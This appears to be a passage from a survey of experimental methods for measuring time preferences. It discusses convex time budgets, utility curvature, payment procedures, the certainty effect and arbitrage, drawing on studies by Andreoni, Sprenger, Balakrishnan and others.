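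The time choices alone could not have identified the curvature of utility. On a price list, a person takes x dollars sooner over y dollars later if x^α is greater than w·y^α, where w is the weight on the later date. That is the same as x being greater than w^(1/α)·y, so only w^(1/α) affects the choice. A patient person with strongly curved utility and an impatient person with linear utility can therefore mark every row alike, although the equivalence is only approximate with background consumption and several different stakes. The log-likelihood, a measure of fit, is −546 for the time choices under linear utility, −327 for the lotteries alone and −873 for the joint model. The joint figure is the sum of the other two, which confirms that the joint model and linear utility explain the time choices equally well. Any α below 1 would have lowered the estimated discount rate, so the fall in the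 rate is not evidence that the correction for curvature was right.

### The convex time budget

A price list offers all of the money on one date or all of it on the other. People with curved utility would often prefer some on each, and how readily they shift money between the dates reveals the curvature directly. This is the idea behind the convex time budget, which Andreoni and Sprenger (2012), in *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets*, introduced. The subject divides a budget between a sooner payment x and a later payment y, at a stated interest rate r for the delay. Ignoring background consumption, a quasi-hyperbolic person whose sooner date is today chooses x and y to maximise

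x^α/α + βδ^k · y^α/α, subject to (1 + r)x + y = m,

where k is the length of the delay and m is what the whole budget would be worth on the later date. Giving up a dollar of x adds 1 + r dollars to y. At the best division the loss and the gain from doing so are equal:

x^(α−1) = (1 + r) · βδ^k · y^(α−1).

Dividing by y^(α−1), taking logarithms and then dividing by α − 1 gives

ln(x/y) = [ln β/(α − 1)] · I + [ln δ/(α − 1)] · k + [1/(α − 1)] · ln(1 + r),

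where I is 1 if the sooner date is today and 0 otherwise. This is a linear regression of the log ratio of the two payments on an immediacy dummy, the delay and the log of the interest factor. The coefficient on the last of these gives α. Dividing the other two coefficients by it gives ln β and ln δ. In effect, β measures how much the interest rate would have to change to offset the attraction of being paid today.

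The person in the example with an α of 0.8 is indifferent between $40 today and $50 in a month, but if they could mix the two at the same interest rate, they would prefer $20 today and $25 in a month to either payment alone. If both dates were a month later, they would choose a sooner payment of about $16. A price list would not detect the preference for mixing.

Andreoni and Sprenger tested the method on 97 undergraduates at San Diego in January 2009. Each subject made 45 decisions, each time dividing 100 tokens between a sooner and a later date. The sooner date was the day of the experiment or 7 or 35 days after it, and the later date was 35, 70 or 98 days after the sooner one. A token was usually worth $0.20 on the later date and between $0.10 and $0.20 on the sooner one, so the annual interest rate ranged from zero to about 1,300%. Subjects also received $5 on each date whatever they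 chose.

The main estimates, with standard errors in brackets, were an annual discount rate of 30.0% (6.4 points), an α of 0.920 (0.006) and a β of 1.004 (0.002). Utility was slightly but significantly curved, and there was no present bias, which surprised Andreoni and Sprenger. That result is not typical of the method. In *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019) collected 220 estimates from 28 articles, some about effort instead of money, and found present bias on average.

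Background consumption matters here too. Suppose someone takes a whole budget of X dollars on the sooner date. With nothing else to spend, their consumption on the two dates is X and 0, which suggests that they don't mind unevenness at all. With background consumption of 10X it is 11X and 10X, which is nearly even. The same choice then fits a much more curved utility function. These are some of the estimates from the same 4,365 allocations:

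| Background consumption and estimation method | Annual discount rate | α | β |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated from the choices, least squares | 30.0% | 0.920 | 1.004 |
| Zero, least squares | 37.1% | 0.897 | 1.007 |
| One cent, with an allowance for corner allocations | 32.4% | 0.977 | 1.023 |
| $7.05 (reported daily spending), least squares | 24.6% | 0.706 | 1.026 |
| $7.05, with an allowance for corner allocations | 27.5% | 0.873 | 1.026 |

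β barely moves, as one would expect when the assumed background is the same on every date. The discount rate moves by about a third, and α moves so much that an exponent means little by itself. Andreoni and Sprenger contrast their 0.920 with the 0.259 from Denmark, which makes the Danes look far more averse to risk. But the Danish figure applies to dollars on top of $25. With that background, someone with an α of 0.259 values an even chance of $20 or nothing at $8.92. A student with the 0.706 and $7.05 from the table values it at $9.06. The two functions differ substantially only at higher stakes: an even chance of $500 or nothing is worth about $128 to the first person and $196 to the second.

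### Corner allocations

About 70% of the allocations put everything on one date, and 36 of the 97 subjects never split their money between dates. Harrison, Lau and Rutström (2013), in *Identifying Time Preferences With Experiments*, object that no theory under consideration produces this pattern. With linear utility, people always put everything on one date unless the interest rate exactly offsets their impatience. With an α below 1 and no background consumption, marginal utility is infinite on a date with no money, so people always put some on both dates. A regression can fit the average allocation well but describe the choices of almost no individual subject.

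If a hundred people have linear utility but different discount rates, each switches from taking all the money sooner to taking it all later at a different interest rate. The average allocation therefore shifts gradually as the interest rate rises, and the regression estimates curved utility even though everyone's utility is linear. When Harrison and colleagues fitted the whole distribution of choices instead of the average, they estimated convex utility, meaning that each additional dollar adds more utility than the last. They find this implausible and conclude that something is wrong with the data.

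Andreoni and Sprenger have partial answers. Corners are possible even when utility is concave, because people have background consumption even on a date with no experimental payment. They also re-estimated the model with a two-limit Tobit regression, which assumes that subjects who chose a corner would have gone further if the budget had allowed it. This adjustment, the allowance for corners in the table, raises α but leaves the discount rate within the same range. The regression still estimates a single α for all 97 subjects. Estimating the parameters separately for each subject avoids this averaging. This was possible for 86 subjects, whose median α was 0.967, median β 1.001 and median annual rate 41%.

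In the 2015 published version of their comparison, Andreoni, Kuhn and Sprenger go further and argue that corner choices, where someone takes all the money at one date, are a strength of the method. A convex budget lets people split the money between dates, which a price list does not, so taking it all later on a convex budget is evidence that a person's utility over these payments is close to linear.

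### Choices that break the rules of demand

The information about curvature comes from the mixed allocations, but sets of choices that include them often violate at least one of two mild requirements shared by almost any model of choice over time. When the interest rate rises and the later value of the budget stays the same, the sooner payment should not rise. When the budget grows at a constant interest rate, neither payment should fall. Each subject made nine sets of five allocations, with the dates fixed within a set, for 873 sets in all. Of these, 249 violate at least one requirement, mostly the one about larger budgets. Violations occur in 239 of the 438 sets with at least one mixed allocation, but in only 10 of the 435 sets with none.

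Part of this contrast arises because a person who always chooses the same corner cannot be inconsistent, while a person who fine-tunes five allocations has many chances to be. Andreoni and Sprenger also note that the slips are small. On average, subjects would have to move only 1.67 tokens, worth $0.42, to satisfy the requirement about larger budgets. In one set they examine closely, only 8 subjects increased the sooner payment when the interest rate rose. By comparison, between 10% and 50% of subjects in standard price-list experiments switch back and forth within a list, which is a much cruder mistake. Small slips would make the estimate of α noisy without necessarily biasing it, but over half of the informative sets contain one, so much of what the regression fits is noise of some kind.

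A different inconsistency, between the budgets and ordinary price lists, is harder to dismiss. The same subjects filled in three price lists, and some rows offered exactly the two end points of a budget they had faced on the computer. Someone who put everything on one date when free to split the money should also choose that date when splitting is impossible. The 36 subjects who never split the money broke this rule 43 times, and in 34 of those cases they were more patient on the budget than on the list. If utility is assumed to be linear in both tasks, the budgets imply a higher discount factor than the lists for 11 of these subjects and a lower one for 2.

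The method's main claimed advantage is that it lowers the estimated discount rate. Across the sample, the median annual rate was 137% from the price lists with linear utility and 41% from the budgets. Subjects with no sign of curvature also show a gap in the same direction, which uncorrected curvature can't explain. So part of the fall in the discount rate comes from posing the question differently. This comparison doesn't show which way of posing it is better.

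### Whether lotteries measure the right curvature

The lottery method depends on the standard model's assumption that one exponent, α, governs both how much people dislike risk and how much they dislike uneven payments over time. Andreoni and Sprenger could test this assumption because their subjects also completed two lottery lists. The median α was 0.513 from the lotteries and 0.967 from the budgets, and the two measures were almost uncorrelated (0.066) among the 77 subjects who had both.

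Correcting the price lists with the lottery exponents nonetheless brought the median annual rate down to 33%, not far from the 41% of the budgets. A researcher who checked one method against the other using only these medians would have taken the result as confirmation. But if lottery curvature were the right correction, the people with the most curvature should also be the people whose price lists overstate their impatience the most. The correlation between the lottery exponent and the overstatement, measured as the gap between the two discount factors, was only −0.092. For the exponent from the budgets it was −0.743. (That second figure flatters the budgets somewhat, because the same 45 allocations produce both the exponent and one of the two discount factors, so an error in one can carry over into the other.)

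Andreoni and Sprenger (2012), in *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*, also test the link by adding risk to the payments. If payments at both dates arrive with the same probability, that probability multiplies both terms of the sum the person maximises, so the best allocation should be the same as when both payments are certain. Instead, subjects divided their money more evenly between the two dates under risk. Andreoni and Sprenger conclude that people have a direct preference for certainty, which would make utility estimated from lotteries the wrong function for payments that are sure to arrive.

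Subjects may also have split the money more often under risk in order to hedge. An independent draw decided each payment, so splitting the money made them less likely to end up with nothing. In later experiments, a single draw decided both payments, which removed this protection, and the share of mixed allocations was between the shares under certainty and under independent risks. Hedging therefore seems to explain some of the effect. This does not support the lottery method, however, because people in the standard model have no reason to hedge between dates.

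### Predicting other choices

If both methods rest on doubtful assumptions, a researcher might still prefer the one that predicts better. Andreoni and colleagues compared them on this basis. Their 64 students, 58 of whom they could analyse, completed four time price lists, two lottery lists and four sheets of budgets with the same dates and interest rates as the price lists. The budgets were on paper, with six possible allocations in each row. Again most people did not mix: 88% of the allocations were at corners. The budgets gave an α of 0.947 and an annual rate of 74.1%, with a standard error of 39 points, compared with 0.549 and 47.2% from the lotteries and price lists together. The table shows the share of choices that each set of estimates predicted correctly:

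| Estimates from | Price-list choices, one set of parameters for everyone | Price-list choices, individual parameters | Budget choices, one set of parameters for everyone | Budget choices, individual parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time and lottery price lists | 81% | 89% | 3% | 16% |
| Convex budgets | 81% | 86% | 45% | 75% |

Even with individual parameters, the lottery-based estimates predict choices on the budgets no better than picking one of the six allocations at random, which would be right 17% of the time. They fail because they predict that subjects will split the money between the two dates, when most subjects chose a corner, taking everything at one date. On a budget that offers $17 in five weeks or $20 in ten, the lottery-based α of 0.549 implies taking about $8 at the earlier date and $10.60 at the later one, while the estimates from the budgets imply about $2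 and $17.50.

The budget estimates predict choices on the price lists well, but this is less informative than it looks. A price list identifies only w^(1/α), so a model with the wrong α predicts those choices equally well if δ is adjusted to match. The budget choices can distinguish between the two exponents, but the comparison favors the exponent that was estimated from those same choices.

To compare the methods more fairly, Andreoni and colleagues used three questions that neither had been fitted to. In a paid auction, subjects named the smallest addition to their sooner payment that they would accept instead of $25 more in the later one. In two hypothetical questions, they named the amount today that was as good as $20 in a month, and the amount in a month that was as good as $20 today. The two methods predicted mean bids of $22.47 and $22.48 in the auction, close to the actual mean of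 $22.36. The budgets better predicted which people would ask for more. Only the budget predictions were significantly related to individual bids in the auction. Both sets of predictions were significantly related to answers to the first hypothetical question, but the lottery-based ones added little once the budget predictions were included.

Neither method explained much of the variation in the auction, and the auction questions probably do not test curvature. Subjects state a single amount on one date that is as good to them as a single amount on another. If they consider those amounts in isolation, α cancels out of the answer, just as it does on a price list. Budgets may predict better because they are a less noisy measure of the terms on which people will wait, whatever the shape of their utility. That is a good reason to use budgets to predict choices between dated payments, but it leaves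 open which α to use when calculating δ.

### Methods that do without utility

Some designs avoid the need to measure curvature. Wiegand, for example, paid participants in chances of winning a fixed prize. Under expected utility theory, twice the chance of a prize is twice as good, so curvature doesn't affect the estimate of impatience. However, this again relies on a theory of risk.

Andreoni and Sprenger mention a proposal by Noor to fix the amounts and let subjects choose the delay. In the running example, the person is indifferent between $40 today and $50 in one month. Suppose we then ask how much longer they would wait for the $50 if the $40 came in one month instead of today. Without present bias, the answer is one more month, whatever the utility of $40 and $50. With the example's parameters, it is 1.75 months, both under linear utility and with an α of 0.8. Getting $40 immediately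 is therefore worth an extra three-quarters of a month of waiting, and this figure requires no assumption about α. But choices between two fixed amounts cannot identify δ, so they measure present bias only in waiting time and not as a value of β.

*Measuring Discounting without Measuring Utility* (Attema, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2016) recovers discount weights by keeping the payment amount fixed and varying only the dates. Suppose a person is indifferent between $50 a week for the next 20 weeks and $50 a week for the 32 weeks after that. Each payment adds the same utility, so the total weight on the first 20 weeks must equal the total weight on the following 32. For an exponential discounter, this implies a δ of about 0.982 per week. Splitting each period in the same way traces out the rest of the discount function. The method needs neither lotteries nor a formula for utility, but it assumes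 that an extra $50 adds the same utility in every week, which fails for someone who is short of money now and expects to be paid next month.

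## Payment costs, doubts about payment and the certainty of cash today

The calculations so far assume that each payment reaches the subject on the stated date at no cost. Suppose instead that an experimenter pays today's money in cash at the end of the session and posts later payments as cheques. The subject is an exponential discounter with linear utility and a monthly δ of 0.88, and would pay $3 to avoid the trouble of depositing a cheque. A $50 cheque next month is then worth 0.88 × (50 − 3) = $41.36 today. In the postponed pair both payments are cheques, so the sooner amount x has to satisfy x − 3 = 0.88 × 47, which gives $44.36. The ratio of the two amounts is a β of 0.93, although this person has no present bias. (The estimated δ is 0.887, slightly too high.)

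Now replace the cost with a 5% chance that a later payment never comes. The $50 is worth 0.95 × 0.88 × 50 = $41.80 today. In the postponed pair the doubt cancels, which leaves $44. The estimate of δ is correct, but β comes out at 0.95. (The doubt takes 5% of any amount, while the $3 matters less as the amounts grow.)

The doubt lowers β only because it applies in full to any delayed payment. If the risk instead built up at 5% a month, the subject would accept $41.80 in both pairs. The estimated β would be 1, and the risk would lower the estimated δ to 0.836.

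### Making the two dates alike

In their experiment on risk and time, Andreoni and Sprenger took unusual care over payment. They recruited only students who lived on campus and had a locked mailbox there, and sent every payment by campus mail. The students addressed their own envelopes and wrote the amounts and dates inside the flaps. Andreoni paid them with personal cheques, which the researchers chose after asking 249 other students how much cash they would take instead. Each subject also got Andreoni's business card, with a promise to deliver a payment by hand immediately if it failed to arrive. In a survey, all 80 subjects said they expected to be paid.

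The students also received a $10 participation fee, half of it with each payment. Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela (2020) explain in *How soon is now?* that someone who puts the whole budget on one date still has a fee to collect on the other, so no choice avoids the trouble of collecting or the mental effort of keeping track of a future payment. With the split fee, the $50 adds its full value to a cheque that the subject with the $3 cost would deposit anyway. They accept $44 in both pairs, and β is 1. But splitting the fee does not correct for a 5% doubt about payment, which still applies to every extra dollar.

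The table gives the β an experimenter would estimate for these two subjects and for someone with a true β of 0.91 who has neither problem.

| Payment procedure | $3 cost | 5% doubt | True β of 0.91 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cash today, cheques later | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Cash today, cheques later, participation fee split between the dates | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| One delivery method for all payments, today's arriving at once | 1.00 | 0.95 to 1.00 | 0.91 |
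| Front-end delay on every payment | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The range in the third row depends on whether the doubt extends to today's payment. People who expect a transfer before they leave the building have less reason to doubt it than people who expect one next month, even if the sender and method are the same. Using the same delivery method for both payments therefore equalises payment costs more reliably than trust. Experimenters use business cards and handwritten envelopes to reduce the doubt itself.

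A front-end delay on every option removes both confounds, but it also hides any real present bias because no option pays today. Andreoni and Sprenger could accept this because they were studying risk, and they set every sooner payment a week away to keep immediacy out of the choices.

An experiment can also include a front-end delay unintentionally. In Andreoni and Sprenger's convex-budget experiment, which gave a β of 1.004, payment "today" meant a cheque in the student's mailbox by the close of the business day. That β might mean that careful payment procedures had removed a spurious present bias, or that students treated even the same-day cheque as a delayed payment.

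### Paying at once or by six o'clock

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested whether those few hours matter. Their subjects were 494 adults from Kibera and Kawangware, two informal settlements in Nairobi. All had accounts with M-Pesa, Kenya's mobile money service, and had previously received transfers through it from the same laboratory. Every payment went out by M-Pesa, including same-day payments, and subjects could withdraw the cash at a shop across the street. The participation fee was again split between the two dates.

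Each subject divided 48 budgets between an earlier and a later date. The earlier date was the day of the session, two weeks after it or four weeks after it. A budget was worth 400 or 600 shillings (about $4 or $6) if taken entirely on the earlier date, and each shilling moved to the later date became between 1.1 and 4 shillings. The median subject spent 146 shillings a day. In some sessions, same-day payments arrived within two hours of the start, usually while subjects were still filling in the final questionnaire. In the others, they arrived by 6 p.m., at least four hours after the session. Within a session, payments came at the same time of day on every date.

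When payment was immediate, subjects put 47.7% of the budget on the earlier date if that date was today, and 44.9% if it was weeks away. In the 6 p.m. sessions the shares were 43.6% and 42.9%. The estimates of β, with standard errors in brackets, depend little on what the model assumes about other consumption:

| Background consumption | β, paid at once | β, paid by 6 p.m. |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0.902 (0.014) | 0.982 (0.029) |
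| Reported daily spending | 0.920 (0.012) | 0.990 (0.024) |
| Estimated from the choices | 0.924 (0.012) | 0.992 (0.026) |

The difference between the columns is statistically significant in every row, with p-values from 0.014 to 0.025. The 6 p.m. estimates are too imprecise to rule out present bias, since a β of 0.95 is within two standard errors of each. Estimates for individual subjects also show less present bias without immediate payment, but the evidence is weaker. The median β was 0.938 with immediate payment and 0.978 without it (p = 0.059). With immediate payment, 61% of subjects had a β below 1, compared with 55% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

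Equal delivery and the split fee make collection costs an unlikely explanation. A shortage of cash is also a poor explanation. Subjects in the immediate sessions were, if anything, less likely to be short of money, and having 1,000 shillings in the bank was unrelated to a person's β. Balakrishnan and colleagues also asked 324 of the subjects how much cash they expected to have on each payment date. If subjects were using the experiment to cover days when they expected to have little cash, they should have moved money toward those days, but on average they moved it slightly away from them. Few subjects treated the budgets as an investment. Even among those with 1,000 shillings saved, only 13.8% always waited for the whole later payment when it at least doubled their money within a month.

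Doubt about payment is harder to exclude, because it would produce the same pattern as present bias in which the present is very short. In the 6 p.m. sessions every payment arrived after the subjects had gone home, so a general distrust of the laboratory would affect all dates and cancel out. In the immediate sessions it would affect only the later payments. But the doubt would have to be large to produce the estimates on its own, with subjects putting the chance of non-payment at 8% to 10%. When asked at the end, 98% said they expected both payments to arrive on time. The case against this confound therefore rests more on that answer and on the subjects' earlier dealings with the laboratory than on the comparison between treatments. Balakrishnan and colleagues also re-estimated β with other statistical methods, another utility function and only the most consistent subjects. The results held,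 but these checks can't rule out distrust, because they all use choices made under the same payment procedures.

One weakness is that all the 6 p.m. sessions took place in 2016, while the immediate ones were spread over 2015 and 2016. Still, the Kenyan adults in the 6 p.m. sessions behaved much like the Californian students whose cheques arrived by the close of business, so a difference between countries is a poor explanation for the present bias in the immediate sessions. Balakrishnan and colleagues see a similar divide among eight convex-budget studies of money: two of the three with immediate payment found substantial present bias, against one of the five with a possible short delay. (Eight studies are few, and meta-analyses of payment delay have many more estimates to work with.)

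### Certainty as a source of present bias

Even someone who trusts the experimenter completely may regard only the present as certain, since something could always prevent them from receiving a future reward, if only their own death. Under expected utility theory, a constant risk of this kind lowers δ, as did the risk that built up at 5% a month, but does not produce present bias. However, many people value certainty more than that theory allows. Reddinger (2025), in *Temptation*, gives the example of a person who is indifferent between $3 for sure and an 80% chance of $4, yet prefers a 40% chance of $4 to a 50% chance of $3. Under the theory, halving both probabilities should leave the person indifferent. This change in preference is the certainty effect, a special case of a pattern that Maurice Allais described in 1953.

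In 2008 Halevy combined the certainty effect with the risk that future rewards won't be paid. Suppose that a promised reward has a 2% chance each month of being lost, and that a person gives any uncertain reward a weight of 0.9 times its probability. Rewards now, in one month and in two months then have weights of 1, 0.9 × 0.98 and 0.9 × 0.98². These are the quasi-hyperbolic weights for a β of 0.9 and a δ of 0.98, but this person prefers the immediate reward only because it is certain.

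If this explanation is right, the present bias should disappear when a coin toss decides whether the person receives the chosen reward. Today's reward is then no longer certain, so its weight falls to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, while the weight on next month's reward falls to 0.441. The ratio of next month's weight to today's is 0.98. For an ordinary present-biased person who obeys expected utility theory, the coin toss halves both weights and leaves the ratio at 0.882.

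Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma tested this in 1995 with hypothetical money. When the rewards were certain, 82% of subjects preferred an immediate sum to one 10% larger four weeks later, but 37% chose the smaller sum when both were delayed by a further 26 weeks. When each reward had only a 50% chance of being paid, the shares were 39% and 33%, so the gap shrank from 45 percentage points to 6. Reddinger objects that nothing was at stake in these choices.

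Halevy's article treated present bias as equivalent to the common ratio effect, in which scaling down two probabilities by the same proportion makes people favour the riskier option, even if neither option was certain at first. Saito, in *Strotz Meets Allais*, showed that one direction of this equivalence is false. The common ratio effect corresponds to hyperbolic discounting, and the narrower certainty effect to quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Chakraborty, Halevy and Saito (2020), in *The Relation between Behavior under Risk and over Time*, give complete proofs. For single dated rewards, they assume that people discount the future only because a constant risk makes it uncertain. Such people show present-biased reversals if and only if they show the certainty effect. The theorem does not establish whether the assumption holds for real people, who may also be impatient for other reasons.

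Andreoni and Sprenger tested for a preference for certainty using only delayed payments, so immediacy could not explain a shift toward the certain payment. In one condition, the sooner payment, a week away, was certain and the later one had an 80% chance of being sent. In another, the chances were 50% and 40%. Expected utility theory predicts the same division of the budget in both, but subjects put about 15 percentage points more of it on the sooner payment when that payment was certain. When the later payment was the certain one, they shifted about 16 points toward it.

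If this is right, doubts about payment can bias estimates of β by more than the size of the doubt. For the person who weights uncertain rewards by 0.9, a 5% doubt about later payments would produce a false β of 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86, where expected utility theory gives 0.95. But nobody in the experiment could be paid immediately, so it doesn't show how much of the present bias in other studies comes from the certainty of immediate payment.

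Critics have focused on another result from the same experiment, that participants split money more evenly between the two payments under risk. Cheung (2013), in *On the Elicitation of Time Preference under Conditions of Risk*, found that this effect fell by about half when a single lottery decided both payments, which ruled out hedging. The effect disappeared among 81 Australian students who chose from price lists, which did not let them split the money. Epper and Fehr-Duda (2015), in a comment on the original article, show that people who distort probabilities and care about the combined risk of the two payments would also split the money more evenly. In another comment, Miao and Zhong (2015) report new choices that are better explained by separate attitudes to risk and to unevenness over time than by a preference for certainty.

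Cheung's price lists are strong evidence against Andreoni and Sprenger's idea that people have one utility function for certain payments and a more curved one for risky payments, since the extra curvature would have made subjects look less patient under risk. The lists provide no evidence against a bonus for certainty, which would have cancelled out because in every row either both payments were certain or neither was. In their 2015 reply, Andreoni and Sprenger maintain that payment risk can be mistaken for present bias.

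### Work that is certain to be done

Most experimenters pay for one choice drawn at random, so even an immediate reward is uncertain when the subject chooses it. If people took this uncertainty into account and present bias came entirely from the certainty of immediate rewards, standard experiments would find no present bias. Yet the Kenyan subjects showed present bias when each choice had a 1-in-72 chance of being paid. Either they treated each choice as though it were the only one, or immediacy also matters for some reason besides certainty.

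Reddinger varied this chance directly, using work instead of money. In the autumn of 2019, online workers divided 360 small counting tasks between a Wednesday and the Wednesday after it. They chose on the Monday before the first workday, and again on that Wednesday just before starting work. Everyone had ten compulsory tasks on each workday, which served the same purpose as a split participation fee, and anyone who finished all three sessions earned a $5 bonus. Of the 206 people who made the Monday choices, 180 finished.

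On Monday and again on Wednesday, subjects made five choices, one at each of five rates of exchange between work this week and work next week. A coin toss decided whether Monday's or Wednesday's choices counted, and a random draw decided which rate counted. In the baseline group, the computer did both only after Wednesday's choices. Other subjects knew from the start which rate would count, or learned the result of the coin toss before choosing on Wednesday, or both. The table shows the chance that a Wednesday choice would take effect, and two sets of estimates from the same data, with standard errors in brackets.

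| What subjects knew on Wednesday | Chance of taking effect | β, two-step | β, pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither the day nor the rate | 10% | 0.895 (0.058) | 1.009 (0.055) |
| The day | 20% | 0.775 (0.128) | 0.921 (0.057) |
| The rate | 50% | 0.336 (0.213) | 0.679 (0.109) |
| Both | 100% | 0.281 (0.190) | 0.581 (0.108) |

Present bias is much stronger in the last row than in the first, and the difference is highly significant with either method. The evidence that certainty is responsible is weaker. The certainty effect predicts a jump between a very likely outcome and a sure one, but the step from 50% to 100% is small and statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.73 in the two-step estimates). Most of the fall in β comes when subjects learn the rate. People may take a choice more seriously when it has a good chance of counting, or they may respond differently when one rate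 is fixed and the total amount of work is easier to foresee. Either explanation would weaken the case for certainty but still suggest that the usual random draw understates present bias.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. An earlier version of the article, Reddinger (2024), led with pooled estimates, which use all four groups to estimate δ and the curvature of effort costs. The 2025 version estimates those two parameters from the baseline group alone, because subjects who knew the rate made only one choice per day that could count, always at the same rate. This avoids giving that rate too much weight, but each other group's β then depends on how its Wednesday choices compare with plans predicted from the baseline group. If a group had already planned on Monday to postpone more than the baseline group did, that would also lower its β.

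The raw choices do show a change of mind within the fully certain group. On Wednesday, many more of its members chose to do almost no work that day than had planned to on Monday. (Reddinger describes postponing as requiring 25% more work at the rate in question, but under the experiment's budget, postponing cuts the total from 360 tasks to 288.) In the study's registry entry, Reddinger (2021) adds that certainty made present bias more intense on average but, as far as the data show, no more common. A few people who put off nearly everything could therefore account for much of the difference.

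## Why money, effort and food give different estimates

People can move money between dates outside an experiment. Consider a subject with a β of 0.7, no other impatience and linear utility, who can borrow and save at 2% a month and is offered $40 today or $50 in one month. They value the later $50 at only 0.7 × 50 = $35, but they do better by choosing it, because they can borrow $49.02 against it today, which is $9.02 more than the sooner payment, and repay the loan when the $50 arrives. However much they want to spend now, they should choose the later payment if waiting earns more than 2% a month and the sooner one if it earns less. Economists call this arbitrage, because the subject profits from the gap between the interest rate in the experiment and the one outside.

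An experimenter would find that $49.02 is as good to this subject as $50 a month later, both when the sooner payment comes today and when it comes in a month. The fitted parameters are a δ of 0.98 and a β of 1, so the experiment has measured the interest rate and missed the present bias entirely. (If borrowing costs 2% but savings earn only 0.1%, arbitrage settles the choice for returns above 2% or below 0.1%, and preferences can still matter in between.)

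Choices over money can fail to reveal time preference even when subjects don't borrow against the experimental payments. *Credit Constraints and the Measurement of Time Preferences* (Dean and Sautmann, 2020) shows that this happens if subjects already spread their ordinary spending optimally over time. In its example, people with logarithmic utility earn 3 in each of two periods and can borrow or save at zero interest. Someone with a discount factor δ of 1 spends 3 in each period, while someone with a δ of ½ spends 4 and then 2. The impatient person gives the later period half the weight but also has half as much to spend in it, which makes an extra dollar then twice as valuable before discounting. These effects cancel, so both people are indifferent between a small payment now and the same payment later, and the experiment cannot distinguish their discount factors.

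This reasoning assumes that subjects consider the payment together with the rest of their finances. A subject who brackets narrowly treats the choice in isolation. With a β of 0.7, such a subject compares $40 with $35 and takes the $40, so their choices over money do reveal β.

### Waiting for payday

The opposite error may arise when people cannot borrow. Someone who is short of cash until payday can look present-biased without being so, like the person with $56 to spend today and $100 on each later date. This apparent bias disappears once the money arrives, whereas true present bias would remain, so comparing people before and after payday can distinguish the two.

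Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016), in *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, randomly assigned 3,821 members of two American internet panels, all with household incomes below $40,000, to a survey that opened about a week before payday or a day after it. In the first of their two studies, subjects divided $500 between two payments mailed four or eight weeks apart, with the earlier one sent either that day or four weeks later. They also chose between completing a survey of 15 to 27 minutes within 5 days and one of 30 minutes within 35 days, then made the same choice with 85 days added to each deadline. The pay for the surveys came on fixed dates, so a shortage of cash gave no reason to prefer either one.

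People surveyed before payday behaved as if they were more present-biased over money, but not over work. If poverty had lowered β itself, both tasks should have changed, so Carvalho and colleagues attribute the difference to liquidity, meaning how much cash people have or can raise. The result for work is weaker evidence than the result for money, because a five-day deadline hardly makes the effort immediate and the task might have missed a change in β. The liquidity explanation also has a weakness. The payments went out by mail, and the median member of the before-payday group finished the survey a day and a half before payday, so much of the money would have arrived after it. Subjects who felt poor while answering could still have produced the result, but those who worked out when the money would arrive would have had less reason to choose that way.

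A cash shortage also does not explain why people would want to restrict their own choices. Yet in *Patience Across Payday* (Dykstra, 2024), a preregistered experiment with 1,229 participants, people were 34% more likely to accept a commitment to the patient option eight days before payday than one day after it. Dykstra takes this as evidence that people's current psychological state affects their decisions about the future.

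### Income shocks in Mali

Dean and Sautmann tested the role of outside finances in 1,013 poor households in Bamako, the capital of Mali. In four consecutive weekly visits, the head of the household chose between amounts from 50 to 400 CFA francs today and 300 francs (about $0.60) in a week, and between the same amounts one and two weeks away. The researchers also recorded income and spending. Their theory makes different predictions about measured impatience, depending on how people bracket and what credit they have:

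| Situation | More savings | Unexpected income | Unexpected expense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow bracketing | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Unlimited credit and saving at one interest rate | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| No borrowing or saving possible | No effect | Less impatient | More impatient |
| Borrowing that costs more as debt rises | Less impatient | Less impatient | More impatient |

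The households' choices fit the last row. They chose more patiently when they had more savings or had received unexpected income, and less patiently after a financial setback. They were also less patient in weeks when they spent more, mainly because of spending on such setbacks and on food and other necessities. A single preference reversal in these data might therefore reflect only a temporary shortage of money.

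Averages over many weeks are more informative, because good and bad weeks offset each other. In Dean and Sautmann's model, if economic conditions are stable and borrowing gets more expensive as debt grows, people are on average more patient about the postponed pair only if they have present bias. The absence of this pattern is not evidence against present bias, because uncertainty about future income pushes the comparison the other way and can hide the pattern in a household with a β below 1. The argument also needs a balance of good and bad weeks, which a study that surveyed everyone just before payday would not have. Dean and Sautmann's survey excluded households that had a savings account or a salaried job at an earlier screening, so we can learn little from it about people with ordinary access to banks.

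Random variation in cash gives stronger evidence than weekly fluctuations that outside finances affect people's answers. Kansikas, Mani and Niehaus (2023), in *Customized Cash Transfers*, found that small changes in Kenyan households' cash flow at the time of a decision affected whether they wanted to defer a transfer. In another Kenyan experiment, Alem, Loeser and Mahajan (2024), in *Intertemporal Choice Bracketing and the Measurement of Time Preferences*, combined repeated choices between dated payments with large cash transfers to randomly chosen people and a savings product that locked money away. In an earlier version of the paper, they report that the transfers made people more patient, which narrow bracketing does not predict. But subjects failed to take the better deal when the savings product and the experimental payments offered equivalent trade-offs. This rules out full arbitrage,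 so outside finances evidently do not fully determine the answers.

### Making arbitrage easy

Students in California have far better access to banks than poor households in Bamako, so arbitrage should be easier to find among them. Andreoni, Gravert and colleagues (2018), in *Arbitrage Or Narrow Bracketing?*, recruited 128 San Diego undergraduates who had accounts at the same bank, and made every payment by instant electronic transfer. The students divided money between today and four weeks later, and between two dates four and eight weeks away. Some chose when to receive up to $21 from the laboratory, and others chose when to pay up to $21 to it. The researchers also varied whether students had to pay $22 of their own money at the start. A final transfer gave every student the same maximum earnings, so a student who maximised the value of their money should have made the same choices in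 every group.

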